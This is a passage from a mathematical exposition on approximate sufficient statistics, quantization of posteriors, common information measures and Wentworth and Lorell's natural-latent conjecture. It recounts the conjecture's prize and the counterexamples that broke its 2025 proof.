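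A small deficiency limits the lost information if the target has few values. For K target values and a deficiency δ of at most 1 − 1/K, the loss is at most δ log(K − 1) plus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. For a two-valued target and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.08 bits.

Lost information is a kind of deficiency for one decision problem, forecasting Y under log-loss. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows that the best forecast from T has an expected log-loss exactly I(X;Y|T) higher than that of the best forecast from X. Le Cam's theorem doesn't cover this problem directly, because log-loss is unbounded.

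### What a group loses

When T = f(X), the function f sorts the data into groups, and we can calculate the loss from the forecasts within each group. The information that X carries about Y is the average of log(p(y|x)/p(y)), and the information that f(X) carries is the average of log(p(y|f(x))/p(y)). Subtracting cancels p(y):

I(X;Y) − I(f(X);Y) = Σ p(x) D_KL[p(y|x) || p(y|f(x))].

The loss is therefore the average divergence between each data value's forecast and its group's forecast, where the group's forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts in the group. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, prove the corresponding identity for a broad family of divergences.

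Lin and Mei apply approximate sufficiency to neural networks trained to recognise which altered images come from the same original. Such a network computes a deterministic summary of an image. They bound its error on a later task by a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the square root of the information the summary loses about another altered copy of the image, and the second measures how much the alterations change the correct answer.

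The identity also explains why it helps to group similar posteriors. For a two-valued target, let q be the probability that Y = 1 given x, and let m be the group's average. When the two are close, the divergence is about

0.72 (q − m)² / (m(1 − m)) bits.

Grouping forecasts with probabilities between 0.50 and 0.52 loses at most about 0.0003 bits, and halving the width of the group cuts the loss to about a quarter. A boundary can separate nearly identical forecasts without harm, because the loss depends only on how far each forecast is from its own group's average. So we don't have to merge every pair of similar neighbours. In the coin example, doing that would have put 0 heads and 1000 heads in the same group.

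### Finding the groups

For a two-valued target, Kurkoski and Yagi (2011), in *Quantization of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels*, give an algorithm that finds the best division into M groups. They show that some deterministic rule is at least as good as every stochastic one, by the same convexity argument that Geiger and Amjad use for clustering. They also note that a symmetric problem can have an asymmetric solution. Suppose a signal matches a fair bit 70% of the time, contradicts it 10% of the time and is otherwise blank. Assigning blanks to the two groups by a coin flip preserves 0.278 bits of information about the fair bit, while always putting them in the same group preserves 0.296.

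Kurkoski and Yagi then sort the data values by their posterior probabilities and show that some optimal rule divides this list into consecutive blocks. There are about 10²¹ ways to divide a thousand values into ten blocks, but we don't need to check them all, because the information kept is a sum of separate contributions from the blocks. The best division of the first 500 values into four blocks must therefore contain the best division of some shorter list into three. Building up from short lists finds the best division of all thousand values in a few million steps.

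When the target has more than two values, some optimal rule still has groups separated by flat boundaries in the space of posteriors, but there is no single order in which to sort the data. Bhatt, Nazer and colleagues (2018) show in *Information-Distilling Quantizers* that finding the best division is NP-hard when the target can have any number of values.

A simpler method, greedy merging, starts with every data value in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger loses the least information. Kartowsky and Tal (2017), in *Greedy-Merge Degrading has Optimal Power-Law*, give a small example where this isn't optimal. Four equally likely data values have posterior probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Greedy merging combines the middle two first and has lost 0.230 bits when two groups remain. Pairing the lower two and the upper two loses 0.191 bits.

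### How the loss falls as groups are added

Kartowsky and Tal prove that greedy merging is nevertheless as good as any method in one respect. When the target has K values, the loss with M groups is at most a constant times

M^(−2/(K−1)),

and earlier work found joint distributions for which no method improves on this power.

The exponent comes from the dimension of the space of posteriors. A posterior over K values has K − 1 free coordinates, so dividing that space into M regions makes each about M^(−1/(K−1)) wide, and the loss grows as the square of the width. The number of data values doesn't appear because only their posteriors matter. *Efficient Representation of Large-Alphabet Probability Distributions* (2022) shows that choosing groups of data values to preserve information is equivalent to rounding probability distributions with the least average KL divergence.

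In the earlier example, where X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y equals 1 with probability X, X carries 0.279 bits about Y. Dividing X into two equal intervals keeps 0.189 bits, four keeps 0.251, and eight keeps 0.270, so each doubling cuts the loss to a little under a third. The general bound is much looser. For a two-valued target, its constant is about 1,800 when the loss is in bits, so it guarantees a loss below one bit only with more than 42 groups. *An Upgrading Algorithm with Optimal Power Law* (2020) gives smaller constants and a faster algorithm.

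The number of values the target can take matters more than the constant. In the hardest cases, halving the loss takes about 1.4 times as many groups when the target has two values, 32 times as many when it has 11, and about 10¹⁵ times as many when it has 101.

### Keeping a fraction of very little information

A summary that loses very few bits may still lose most of the available information. In the earlier example with a thousand data values, whose posteriors run from 0.5 to 0.500001, there are only 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ bits of information to lose, and a constant summary loses all of them. Summarizing the values by two groups of 500 keeps 75% of that information, and using ten groups of 100 keeps 99%.

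Bhatt and colleagues ask how many groups are needed to keep a given fraction of I(X;Y). For a two-valued target, the number needed in the worst case grows only as log(1/I(X;Y)). If the data carry a trillionth of a bit, their theorem guarantees keeping 90% of it with about 21,000 groups. Kartowsky and Tal's bound gives the same guarantee only with about 135 million groups.

The logarithm is unavoidable. Consider 20 data values, each a quarter as likely as the one before but with a posterior twice as far above one half. If all the posteriors are close to one half, the stronger evidence from rarer values offsets their rarity, so most values contribute about equally to the total information. Any group that spans many of them loses most of their contributions. The best division into two groups keeps only about 18% of the information, and this fraction falls as the list grows.

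For a target with K values, Bhatt and colleagues show that roughly (log(K/I(X;Y)))^(η(K−1)) groups are enough to keep a fraction η of the information. They also prove that no guarantee can hold for targets of every size, using an example with many independent noisy bits. With a thousand copies of our pair, the data carry 531 bits about the target, but a summary with M values keeps at most 0.64 log M bits, so keeping half would take more than 2^414 groups.

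### Many observations and few parameters

A coin's bias can take infinitely many values, so bounds that depend on K don't help. But the posteriors after n flips all lie along a single curve, indexed by the number of heads, and dividing a curve takes far fewer groups than dividing the whole space of distributions.

Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, study n independent observations whose distribution depends on d parameters. For n rolls of a six-sided die, d is 5, and an exact summary records how often each face came up. There are about n^d/d! possible sets of counts, so the summary's length grows as d log n. For 1,000 rolls, it is 43 bits.

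But n rolls determine each probability only to within an error of order 1/√n. Rounding the estimates to a grid with spacing of that order leaves about √n positions per parameter, or n^(d/2) in all, so the length becomes (d/2) log n plus a constant that depends on how fine the grid is. For 1,000 rolls of the die, the first term is about 25 bits.

Hayashi and Tan judge a summary by how well someone can rebuild the distribution of the data from it, as Le Cam does, but they average the error over a prior on the parameters. They consider two error measures:

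- **Total variation distance.** Under some smoothness conditions, (d/2) log n is enough to make the average error vanish as n grows. Allowing a larger error doesn't reduce this leading term, as long as the error stays below its maximum by some fixed amount.
- **KL divergence from the rebuilt distribution to the true one.** For exponential families, which include coins and dice, the same length is again enough to make the error vanish, and allowing any fixed error doesn't reduce the leading term. For other families, their proof that this length is enough allows an average error of d/2 nats.

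Their definitions allow the rule that produces the summary to be stochastic, but the rules they construct are deterministic. These rules calculate an estimate from the data and round it to the grid. Only the reconstruction is random. It picks one of the unrounded values that round to the same grid point, then draws data consistent with that value. The lower bounds also apply to stochastic rules, even ones that use the true parameters instead of the data, so adding noise to the summary can't reduce the leading term of its length, (d/2) log n.

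### Rounding 1,000 flips

With a uniform prior on the bias, the exact count has an entropy of 9.97 bits but carries only about 4.38 bits of information about the bias. The second figure comes from Clarke and Barron's formula, which has the leading term (d/2) log n. Hayashi and Tan use this formula for the simplest version of their lower bound. A summary can't carry more information than its length, so it would need at least 21 values to keep all 4.38 bits.

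Suppose we sort the counts into equal groups of w neighbours and keep only the group. On average, this loses about as much information as adding an error to the count that is uniform over a range of width w. Such an error has variance w²/12, while the count itself has variance nθ(1 − θ) when the bias is θ. If we treat the distributions as normal, the loss at that bias is about

½ log(1 + w² / (12nθ(1 − θ))) bits.

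With 32 groups, w is about 31 counts, or a grid of width 0.031 for the bias, close to 1/√1000. The formula gives a loss of 0.20 bits at a bias of 0.5 and 0.46 bits at 0.1, where the count is less noisy and so rounding loses more information. The table averages over all biases, with small corrections for the non-normal shape and for the ends of the range.

| Groups | Bits to store | Bits about the bias | Bits lost |
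|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 (exact count) | 9.97 | 4.38 | 0 |
| 128 | 7 | 4.34 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.24 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 5 | 4.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.49 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.75 | 1.63 |

Shortening the exact count from 10 bits to 7 loses only 0.04 bits of information about the bias, but shortening it from 5 bits to 4 loses half a bit.

A random draw from the posterior distribution of the bias, the stochastic summary we seeded earlier, carries about 3.9 bits about the bias, slightly less than the 32 groups do. Noise has a small advantage if we measure the summary's size by I(X;T), the information it carries about the flips. A deterministic summary with 21 equal groups matches the random draw on this measure, at about 4.4 bits, but carries only 3.7 bits about the bias.

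The equal groups do badly on Le Cam's worst-case measure. With 32 groups, the first contains the counts from 0 to about 30. The count from a coin that never lands heads always falls in this group, and the count from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.01 almost always does, so data rebuilt from the group alone would have nearly the same distribution for both coins. But the first coin always gives zero heads, while the second does so about four times in 100,000. The rebuilt distribution must therefore be wrong by about one half or more for one of them, although the average information lost is only 0.38 bits. Making the groups narrower where the fraction of heads is near 0 or 1 reduces this error.

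## When can each of two observations determine the same summary?

The results so far concern one set of data and one target. Now suppose there are two observations, X1 and X2, and we want a deterministic summary that meets three conditions: it can be worked out from X1 alone, it can be worked out from X2 alone, and it accounts for everything the two have in common. Fixing the noise in advance did not handle all three conditions together well.

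### Two kinds of common information

Information theorists measure what two observations share in two ways, besides mutual information. In 1973, Gács and Körner asked for the richest variable that two people can each compute from their own observation without ever disagreeing:

K(X1;X2) = max H(W), where W = f(X1) = g(X2).

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two camera systems at a road junction, from different manufacturers, that use different labels. One outputs "car" for every object the other labels "sedan" or "SUV". The finest labelling on which the two can always agree has three values: light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person.

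We can find this labelling with a graph that has a point for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and a link between a value of X1 and a value of X2 if the two can occur together. W must have the same value at both ends of every link, so it is constant on each connected piece of the graph. The label of the piece, which we call the block B, can be computed from either observation, so K = H(B).

Wyner proposed the second measure in 1975. Two microphones that record one speaker each add their own noise, so neither recording determines the voice exactly. But the voice explains all the dependence between the recordings. Wyner's common information is the smallest amount of information that such an explanation can carry:

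C(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;W), over all W that make X1 and X2 conditionally independent.

Mutual information lies between the two. Because both observations determine B, the chain rule gives I(X1;X2) = H(B) + I(X1;X2|B), which is at least K. If W makes the observations independent, the data processing inequality gives I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;W) ≤ I(X1,X2;W). Therefore

K ≤ I ≤ C.

For the noisy bits, all four pairs can occur, so the graph is in one piece and K = 0. The mutual information is 0.531 bits. Wyner showed that the best W is a hidden fair bit, with X1 and X2 as separate copies of it that are each wrong with probability 0.053. The copies then differ with probability 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 = 0.1, as they should. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, give the resulting formula. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, it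 is

C = 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(0.053) = 1 + 0.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits.

Wyner's hidden bit is a stochastic summary of the pair. If X1 and X2 differ, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and even if both are 0, it is 1 about 0.3% of the time. Karakasis and Saad also consider the case where W must be a function of the two observations. For the noisy bits, the function that explains the pair with the least information is X1 or X2 itself, which requires a full bit. Allowing randomness in W reduces the information required, as it did in the information bottleneck.

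### Why a little noise removes the shared function

If X2 is a perfect copy of a fair bit X1, then Gács and Körner's K, the mutual information I and Wyner's C are all 1 bit. If the copy is wrong one time in a million, I is 0.99998 bits and C is 0.999999 bits, but K is zero. K falls to zero because the rare errors link the two halves of the graph, and its definition takes no account of how probable a link is. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that C is a uniformly continuous function of the joint distribution, whereas K is discontinuous.

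Using long blocks doesn't let the two observations determine a larger shared summary per pair, although in the information bottleneck it lets deterministic summaries approach the best stochastic ones. Suppose two people each see one side of a long series of independent pairs and want to compute values that match with probability approaching 1. Gács and Körner proved that the two people can extract only K bits per pair, which is zero for the noisy bits.

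Yu and Tan give a test for whether K is positive when the observations have finitely many values. K is positive only if some non-constant function of X1 is perfectly correlated with some function of X2. The highest correlation for the noisy bits is 0.8, so K = 0. Two normally distributed variables also have K = 0 unless one determines the other, although their mutual information can be arbitrarily large.

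One remedy is to tolerate a small disagreement. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard require only that H(f(X1)|X2) is at most some small δ. For the one-in-a-million copy, H(X1|X2) is about 0.00002 bits, so X1 itself would count as shared information.

### The two definitions of a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell allow errors of this kind in both requirements. A latent Λ is a variable specified by its distribution given the two observations, P(Λ|X1,X2), and they judge it by the following errors, all measured in bits.

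- **Mediation:** I(X1;X2|Λ), the dependence between the observations that Λ leaves unexplained.
- **Stochastic redundancy:** I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1), the extra information about Λ that comes from seeing the second observation as well as the first.
- **Deterministic redundancy:** H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one observation.

A stochastic natural latent has small errors of the first two kinds, and a deterministic natural latent has small errors of the first and third. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas are nearly independent given the temperature, and measuring either chunk gives the temperature very precisely.

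The two kinds of redundancy are related by the chain rule:

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

The last term is the noise entropy of the latent. A deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one, and its stochastic errors are no larger than its deterministic errors. The converse fails because adding irrelevant coin flips to Λ increases its deterministic redundancy errors but not its stochastic ones.

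The gaps between K, I and C are also errors of this kind. If a variable is an exact function of each observation, its mediation error is I(X1;X2) minus its entropy, so the smallest possible error is I − K. If a variable W mediates exactly, its two stochastic redundancy errors add up to I(X1,X2;W) − I(X1;X2), and the smallest possible total is C − I. For the noisy bits, I − K is 0.531 bits and C − I is 0.342 bits.

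The table compares four latents for the noisy bits. Where the two redundancy errors differ, it gives both.

| Latent Λ | Mediation | Stochastic redundancy | Deterministic redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0 and 0.469 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.007 | 0.235 each | 0.235 each |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 0 | 0.171 each | 0.298 each |

None of these is a good natural latent. Wyner's hidden bit has the lowest total if we count stochastic redundancy, 0.342 bits, but its deterministic total is 0.596 bits, higher than a constant's. Among functions of the two bits, X1 and X2 have the lowest deterministic total, 0.469 bits.

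### When the conditions hold exactly

For all discrete observations, if any latent satisfies the stochastic conditions with zero error, then the block label B satisfies the deterministic conditions with zero error. The proof uses the same graph as before.

Suppose Λ is the latent, and take any x1 and x2 that can occur together. By redundancy, someone who knows x1 learns nothing more about Λ from x2, and someone who knows x2 learns nothing more from x1. So

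P(Λ|x1) = P(Λ|x1,x2) = P(Λ|x2).

Every link in the graph therefore joins two values that give the same distribution for Λ. Since links connect all the values in a block, they all give the same distribution. Once we know the block, the observations contain no further information about Λ. Yu and Tan use this argument to show that K stays the same if we allow noisy shared variables and measure them by I(X1,X2;W).

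Suppose some latent value λ could occur in two different blocks. Given λ, X1 could then be in the first block and X2 in the second. By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent given λ, so both could happen at once. But no link joins the two blocks, so such a pair is impossible. Each λ therefore belongs to a single block, and B is a function of Λ.

Thus λ contains the block B and otherwise only noise unrelated to the observations. Since X1 and X2 are independent given λ, they are also independent given B. B is a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, so it is a deterministic natural latent with no error, and K, I and C are all equal.

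The original latent is B plus noise, and coarsening removes that noise without loss. This resembles the result for exact sufficiency, where we could coarsen any sufficient summary to the minimal one.

Exact natural latents are rare. If every pair of values has positive probability, there is only one block, so an exact natural latent exists only if X1 and X2 are independent. Having more than one block doesn't guarantee that an exact natural latent exists. If we attach the same fair coin flip to both noisy bits, there are two blocks and K is 1 bit, but I is 1.531 bits and C is 1.873 bits because the noisy bits are still dependent within each block. The shared coin is the most informative exactly redundant variable, but it doesn't mediate between X1 and X2.

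### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The main theorem in Wentworth and Lorell is that if a latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and another latent R is deterministically redundant, meaning that either observation alone determines it, then Λ determines R.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between the two observations. Information at both ends must have gone through the pipe. The proof makes this precise. Suppose someone knows Λ but is still unsure about R. Learning X1 would settle R, and since X2 also determines R, this would rule out some values of X2. But by mediation, X1 gives no further information about X2 once Λ is known. So Λ must already determine R.

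With errors, the same argument takes two uses of the chain rule. First,

H(R|Λ) = I(R;X1|Λ) + H(R|Λ,X1),

and the last term is at most H(R|X1). Next, adding X2 can only increase the information in the first term, so

I(R;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(R;X1|Λ,X2),

and the last term here is at most H(R|X2). Putting these together gives

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).

The errors simply add, with no logarithms or square roots. Three properties of a deterministic natural latent follow, each up to the sum of the relevant errors:

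- **Minimality.** The latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it. No mediator contains less.
- **Maximality.** The latent is a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable. No redundant variable contains more.
- **Uniqueness.** Any two deterministic natural latents determine each other.

Wentworth and Lorell test the bound on the two batches of 1000 coin flips, with the bias as Λ and the median flip of the first batch as R. The bias mediates exactly and the first batch determines R, so the only error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R given the second batch. Their bound counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives about 0.12 bits for H(R|Λ). If we use the two errors separately, as above, the bound is 0.058 bits. The actual value is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here.

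For stochastic redundancy, the theorem is weaker and needs another assumption. Let X1, X2 and Λ be independent fair bits. Λ mediates because there is no dependence between X1 and X2 to explain. Let R be 1 if X1 and Λ differ and 0 otherwise. R is independent of the pair (X1, X2), so its stochastic redundancy errors are zero. But Λ doesn't determine R, and someone who knows Λ can use R to recover X1.

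Wentworth and Lorell exclude such cases by redrawing one of the latents from its distribution given the observations, with fresh noise. Even then, the theorem shows only that Λ contains all of R's information about the observations. R may also contain noise that Λ does not determine. Their example is a latent consisting of a coin's bias and the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day. It is as good a stochastic natural latent for the flips as the bias alone, so stochastic natural latents are not unique.

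### What two agents can guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's main application is translation between two agents, Alice and Bob. They assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2 but may use different latents to explain the dependence between X1 and X2. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses.

She has this guarantee if and only if her latent is a deterministic natural latent. The "if" half follows from minimality. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X1 as his latent, since X1 and X2 are independent given X1. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could instead use X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2. These are the two redundancy conditions, and her latent mediates by assumption.

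The noisy bits have no natural latent. If Alice uses X1 as her latent and Bob uses X2, both latents mediate perfectly and the agents agree on every prediction. But Alice's latent has 0.469 bits of entropy given Bob's, so Bob's latent does not exactly determine hers.

If the guarantee holds to within ε bits for every exact mediator that Bob could use, then each of Alice's redundancy errors is at most ε. Conversely, if her redundancy errors are ε, then a translation is guaranteed to within 2ε plus Bob's mediation error.

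For the guarantee to hold, the agents must agree on both the probabilities and how to divide the world into X1 and X2. The theorem also doesn't help either of them find the translation. Its "only if" half relies on Bob being free to use the raw observation X1 as an explanation. If we could justify excluding such latents, a weaker condition might be enough for Alice.

Both conditions for a natural latent also become harder to satisfy as the number of observations grows. Karakasis and Saad describe three observations in which each pair shares one fair coin flip that the third lacks. Any two of them have 1 bit of common information by both Wyner's measure and Gács and Körner's. For all three together, Wyner's measure rises to 3 bits and Gács and Körner's falls to zero.

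### What approximation adds

The block proof fails if the conditions hold only approximately. In the two batches of coin flips, every pair of counts is possible, so the graph has a single block, and its label explains none of the 3.9 bits of dependence between the batches. Two counts joined by a likely link give similar distributions for the bias, but the small differences add up over many links, as they did when we tried to merge neighbouring counts.

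The table gives the errors of several latents for the two batches, with the same normal approximation as before.

| Latent Λ | Mediation | Stochastic redundancy, each | Deterministic redundancy, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| First binary digit of the bias | 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| First four digits | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| First ten digits | under 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Exact bias | 0 | 0.5 | infinite |
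| Number of heads in all 2000 flips | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The exact bias comes close to satisfying the stochastic conditions. One batch gives 4.4 bits of information about it, and a second adds only half a bit. But its deterministic errors are infinite, because the flips leave infinitely many of its digits undetermined. Unlike the noise in the exact case, these digits can't all be removed without losing shared information, because the digits around the fourth contain some of it.

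Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls, because either batch gives about the same estimate. For a coin, each doubling of the number of flips adds about half a bit of information about the bias. With more flips, the stochastic redundancy error therefore stays at about half a bit but becomes a smaller share of the total information. A six-sided die has five free parameters, so its error is about 2.5 bits.

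The last row of the table shows why we can't just recompute a summary from all the data. The total number of heads is a deterministic function of the 2000 flips and a sufficient statistic for the bias. But subtracting one batch's count from the total gives the other's, so knowing the total makes the batches more dependent. Neither batch determines the total, either. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about the average frequencies in a series of die rolls. The small uncertainty in the bias prevents us from recovering the exact counts from it, so some of the noise in a stochastic latent can be useful.

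Even so, the deterministic errors are only a little larger than the stochastic ones in this example. The stochastic errors total about 1 bit for the exact bias, and the deterministic errors total about 1.5 bits for the first four digits. The noisy bits are similar, with totals of 0.342 for Wyner's hidden bit and 0.469 for X1. If the copy is wrong only one time in a million, the totals are 0.0000204 and 0.0000214, respectively.

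### The conjecture

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent exists for X1 and X2 with errors of at most ε, then a deterministic natural latent also exists, with errors of roughly ε. The deterministic latent need not resemble the stochastic one. They say that deterministic latents had always given cleaner guarantees, but that they kept to stochastic ones in earlier work because they feared losing generality. If the conjecture is true, using only deterministic latents loses little generality.

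In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They would accept a bound of 2ε or 3ε and use their judgement about anything much larger. They also set two firmer requirements for the bound.

The first was that it should go to zero as ε does. This excludes the earlier seeding results, which add a constant or a logarithmic term.

The second was that the bound should hold for every ε, not only approximately for small values. Without some such limit on the error, the problem would be trivial, because a constant is always a deterministic latent with total error I(X1;X2). They were also willing to pay part of the prize for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar conjectures.

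The bounty set a limit of ε on each error separately. A proof could instead compare the sums of the three errors, which changes the constant by at most a factor of three, since the largest error is between a third of the sum and the whole sum. Wentworth and Lorell's own 2025 proof failed. The computer-checked proof that Lorell (2026) announced in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* compares the sums.

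## Why did the 2025 proof for approximate natural latents fail?

Wentworth and Lorell published a proof of their conjecture in August 2025, four months after offering the prize. It failed because the first step, which they expected to multiply the errors by at most 9, can multiply them by any amount. The proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), starts from a latent Λ whose three stochastic errors are each at most ε. It has three steps:

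1. Resample the latent. This replaces Λ with Λ′, a fresh draw from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone.
2. Move to a latent that is at least as good as Λ′ on all three errors and is Pareto-optimal, meaning on the Pareto frontier for those errors.
3. Merge any two latent values that can occur with the same value of X2.

### What each step was meant to cost

After resampling, X1 adds no information about Λ′ once X2 is known, so I(Λ′;X1|X2) is zero. A lemma that Wentworth and Lorell had published the day before was supposed to show that the other redundancy error, I(Λ′;X2|X1), was below 9ε.

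The same lemma was meant to bound the mediation error. I(X1;X2|Λ) and I(X1;Λ|X2) are also the errors we would get by treating X1 as a latent for the observations Λ and X2. Redrawing X1 from X2 gives the same joint distribution as redrawing Λ from X2, because both make X1 and Λ independent given X2. The mediation error should therefore also stay below 9ε.

The second step costs nothing by definition, and it gives the latent a useful structure. A Pareto-optimal latent minimises some weighted sum of the three errors, so shifting a little probability from one latent value to another can't lower that sum. Let a be the weight on I(Λ;X2|X1) and c the weight on mediation. If two latent values λ and μ can both occur with the same pair (x1, x2), and the latent depends on the data only through X2, the condition becomes

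(a + c) log[P(x1|λ)/P(x1|μ)] = a log[P(x2|λ)/P(x2|μ)].

The right side doesn't involve x1. The proof assumes that every combination of values has positive probability in the original distribution, so we can vary x1 while holding x2 fixed. The left side must then stay constant, so the ratio P(x1|λ)/P(x1|μ) is the same for every x1. Both distributions sum to 1, so the ratio is 1, and λ and μ give the same distribution for X1.

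Merging λ and μ therefore loses nothing. After all such mergers, no two latent values share a value of X2, so X2 determines the latent. The latent then has no noise entropy, so H(Λ|X1) equals I(Λ;X2|X1). The final error would be 0 for one deterministic redundancy condition, and at most 9ε for the other condition and for mediation.

Pareto-optimality is not enough without resampling. For the noisy bits, the best known stochastic latent has a total error of 0.269 bits, while the best deterministic total is 0.469 bits, so no merging could make that stochastic latent deterministic without increasing its error. In the comments on the proof, one author says that when they optimised latents numerically without resampling, the results often lacked the structure the proof needs. The second step is also non-constructive, since it shows that a suitable latent exists but gives no method for finding it.

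### Where the 9 came from

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) begins its proof of the lemma by shrinking the errors. It defines a variable Γ that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. Replacing Λ with Γ multiplies every error in the lemma by exactly p, both before and after resampling. Any counterexample with large errors would therefore give another with arbitrarily small errors, so it seemed enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.

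Next, the proof replaces the KL divergence with a geometric distance. For two nearly equal distributions, the divergence in nats is approximately

D_KL(P||Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)².

If we use the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates, the sum is an ordinary squared distance. Unlike KL divergences, distances obey the triangle inequality, so a direct route is never longer than a detour.

We can bound the distance between the distribution of Λ given X2 and the distribution of the resampled latent given X1 in three steps. The first goes from the distribution of Λ given X2 to its distribution given both observations, the second from there to its distribution given X1, and the third from there to the distribution of the resampled latent given X1. The first two distances are the original redundancy errors. The third is no larger than the first, because averaging two sets of distributions in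 the same way can't increase the distance between them. Each distance is at most √(ε/2) on average, so the total is at most 3√(ε/2) on average. Squaring this bound and doubling it gives 9ε.

Numerical tests seemed to support the lemma. Wentworth and Lorell searched for the worst case and found a resampled error about 4 times the sum of the two original redundancy errors. When they added the mediation error to that sum, the worst ratio was about 1. They expected a more direct proof with two steps to reduce the factor of 9 to 4.

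### The shrinking step

Jeremy Gillen commented soon after publication that the shrinking step "feels like magic". That October, while working through the proof, Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this step was incompatible with the approximation that followed.

The approximation needs the ratio P/Q to be close to 1 for every outcome that matters. Shrinking multiplies most of the probabilities in P and Q by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. Suppose one outcome has probability z under P and a millionth of that under Q, and one other outcome has all the remaining probability. For small z, the divergence is about 12.8z nats but the approximation gives 2.0z, which is too low by a factor of 6.4 however small z becomes.

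The neglected terms go to zero, as the first reply to Gillen and Harwood's comment pointed out, but the term that the approximation keeps goes to zero at the same rate. The neglected terms therefore never become small relative to it.

The lemma fails in an example with two detectors of a rare event, X1 and X2. Let X2 be 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. X1 copies X2, except that it misses each 1 with probability 1/2. Let the latent Λ be X1. Mediation then holds exactly, X1 determines Λ, and the only error is H(X1|X2), which is s bits.

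Now resample from X2. Whenever X2 is 1, Λ′ is a fresh coin flip, so it can be 1 even when X1 is 0. Someone who has seen only X1 = 0 gives this a probability of about s/4, while someone who also knows that X2 = 1 gives it a probability of one half. The redundancy error I(Λ′;X2|X1) is now about

s × (¼ log(1/s) + 0.36) bits.

This is 2.9 times the original error for an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, 5.3 times for one in a million, and 10.3 times for one in a trillion. The mediation error rises from zero to the same amount. The example contains some zero probabilities, which the lemma excludes, but replacing them with small enough positive ones barely changes the errors.

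Resampling from X1 would leave this latent unchanged. But resampling from either observation fails if we combine two independent copies of the example and swap the observations in the second copy.

### Counterexamples and rounding errors

Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample had a resampled error more than 10 times the larger of the two original redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell adapted it into a family in which this ratio grows in proportion to a parameter. They set the parameter to 20 million and used probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. In another counterexample, which also counted the mediation error among the original errors, the resampled error was 9.77 times the largest original error and 3.39 times their sum. The earlier search had suggested that the ratio to the sum was limited to about 1.

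Such cases are easy to mistake for rounding errors because ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so 1 − 10⁻⁹¹ rounds to exactly 1. Wentworth and Lorell had already seen similar violations in their searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his code. He and Harwood confirmed the counterexample with SymPy, a Python library that can calculate to arbitrary precision. They later found that SymPy itself sometimes lost precision without warning, and switched to Mathematica.

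The refutation invalidated the proof but left the conjecture open. In the detector example, Λ = X1 is already deterministic, so a good deterministic latent exists even though resampling damages it. Wentworth and Lorell had by then rewritten their main paper on natural latents to use deterministic ones. Its theorems about those latents don't depend on the failed proof, but Wentworth and Lorell had relied on that proof in thinking that the change lost little generality.

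### What survived

While trying to repair the lemma, Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker inequality with help from a language model. Let P be the original joint distribution of the data and Λ. Let Q be the same distribution with Λ redrawn from X1 alone, and S the same with Λ redrawn from X2 alone. Let R apply both changes in turn, so that it gives Λ the distribution that Λ′ has given X1. Then

D_KL(P||R) ≤ D_KL(P||Q) + D_KL(P||S).

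The proof splits D_KL(P||R) exactly into D_KL(P||Q) + D_KL(Q||R). The second term is at most D_KL(P||S), because averaging over X2 can't increase a divergence. So D_KL(P||R) is at most D_KL(P||Q) + D_KL(P||S), which is the sum of the two original redundancy errors, with no extra factor.

This inequality measures how well R predicts the original latent, but the lemma requires R to predict the resampled latent, and the error in that prediction is D_KL(S||R). In the detector example, R assigns almost no probability to the latent being 1 when X1 is 0. The original latent is never 1 in that case, so D_KL(P||R) is only 0.86s bits. The resampled latent sometimes is, which is why D_KL(S||R) reaches 10.3s bits when s is one in a trillion.

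Lorell avoided this problem in October 2025 by changing the measure of error to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions U and V with their average M:

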